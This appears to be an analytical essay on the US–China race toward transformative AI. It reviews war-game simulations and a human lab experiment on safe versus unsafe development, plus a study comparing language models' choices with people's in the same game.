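Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. They signed their first strategic arms control agreement, SALT I, nine years later. In between, the Soviet Union went from about 100 intercontinental missiles to about 1,500. Talking may have helped the superpowers reach an agreement, but it didn't slow the race in the meantime. If transformative AI is only a few years away, the United States and China have less time to reach an agreement than the superpowers did.

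### War games

Nobody has yet negotiated a truce over transformative AI, so researchers have tried simulating one. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, though some at conferences had as many as 60.

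The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and a large technology company from each country. A turn represents two years. In each turn, every team decides how to use its research capacity and takes up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty, stealing a rival's research or blockading Taiwan. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. When a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

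The players in only a "few games" agreed to slow down or develop this AI jointly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no exact number. After an agreement, the facilitator secretly asked each side whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. At least one team with substantial research capacity usually cheated.

Players were just as reluctant to slow down alone. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait because of safety concerns, and no team took it. At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance, and who would have known of the dangers. Knowing about a shared risk doesn't seem to be enough to make players hold back, at least in a game.

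The games offer only indirect evidence about the effects of a close race. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, but agreements were rare. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, however, that large differences in military or cyber strength between the American and Chinese sides made the outcome worse. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader, as Powell's theory predicts. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI and the other in cyber operations, so the side behind in AI could steal the leader's advances.

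Timing mattered more than closeness. Talks that began late, with advanced AI about to arrive, usually failed or produced hasty deals that someone broke. The best results came when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strong verification. The facilitators also came to think that the two countries often needed a promise that each could keep its independence and system of government whoever finished first. Such a promise makes losing less terrible, so the follower has less reason to attack at the last minute.

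The games are an uncertain guide to how real governments would behave. The facilitators designed the game, judged the results of players' actions and reported the patterns. They relied partly on memory, because they had completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, some of whom had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. Players also know that a game will soon end and that nobody can punish them afterwards, which encourages late cheating. That would be a serious flaw in a simulation of trade talks, but it matters less here because a decisive breakout would also leave the victim unable to retaliate.

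### A race between pairs of strangers

Laboratory experiments give up realism for control. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked them to run competing technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Players also earned points in each round:

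| | The rival chooses safe | The rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **This player chooses safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **This player chooses unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

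To show what kind of game this is, we calculated a player's expected points in a nine-round race if both players make the same choice in every round. The table gives the results.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, players should choose unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, the table looks like a trust dilemma, but a player who chooses unsafe just once still wins the prize against a rival who always chooses safe. That strategy is worth about 103 points at 60 percent and 99 at 90 percent, compared with 59 for staying safe. Because any lead wins, a small amount of cheating is most tempting when the players are tied. The threat that the rival will respond in the next round discourages that cheating.

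Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Players were more cautious at 60 percent than at 10, but raising the risk further had no detectable effect. This suggests that stronger warnings about AI may not produce restraint on their own, although the losses in the experiment were small and fell only on the winner.

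The rival's behaviour had a much larger effect. If the rival had just chosen unsafe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high. People seemed to try to match the other side, as players should in a trust dilemma, so an early unsafe choice could lead to a series of them. But players in the experiment always saw what the rival had done in the previous round, while a government might not find out for months.

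The finding about position is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest model, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing unsafe, but only if both players had chosen safe in the previous round. If both had chosen unsafe, adding up the model's coefficients gives odds about 23 percent higher for each step. The association after mutual safety was not statistically significant when the model left out players' first choices. Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they warn against interpreting the results as causal.

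The experiment doesn't settle what happens when players are tied. The statistical models treat the effect of a player's lead as a straight line, so they would miss a rise in unsafe choices among level players. Every race began level, and many players chose unsafe in the first round, which at least shows that parity didn't make them cautious. But players couldn't communicate or sign an agreement, so the result is evidence of how tempting a close race is without a truce. The experiment didn't test whether parity would help players negotiate one.

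Two further differences limit what the experiment can show about states. The loser faced no danger from the winner's unsafe development, so the game left out the shared risk of catastrophe that is central to the case for restraint. Participants also decided alone, in under two minutes, with £2 at stake, while a government has advisers, intelligence agencies and much more to lose.

### The same race with language models

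*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven AI language models in the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

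GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but it didn't play like a person. The rival's last move was the best predictor of choices by both humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but it was a poor predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent.

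People's choices also differed greatly from theory. Pham and colleagues reconstructed a model from the original experiment of how strategies spread when players copy successful ones. In that model, unsafe choices make up 99 percent of play at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle risk and only 2 percent at the highest. Among people, the share of unsafe choices barely changed between the middle and highest risks. Theories of the AI race that assume leaders will stop once the danger crosses a threshold may therefore overstate the threshold's effect.

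In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead, roughly as the fear of falling behind would suggest. The pattern reversed when the researchers told the model that the company's executive was more willing to take risks. One likely reason is that the unsafe option makes a player faster, so players who choose it often tend to be in front. This also confounds the human data, and would confound any study of real countries that compared leaders with followers.

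The models' choices may not reflect much understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a choice would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Replacing the words "safe" and "unsafe" with arbitrary letters could change how it played, even though the rules were the same.

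These results are weak evidence of how governments behave. They would matter more if governments began asking such models for advice about a rival, because the wording of the request could affect the answer. In the models tested this way, changing the executive's description from most cautious to most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.
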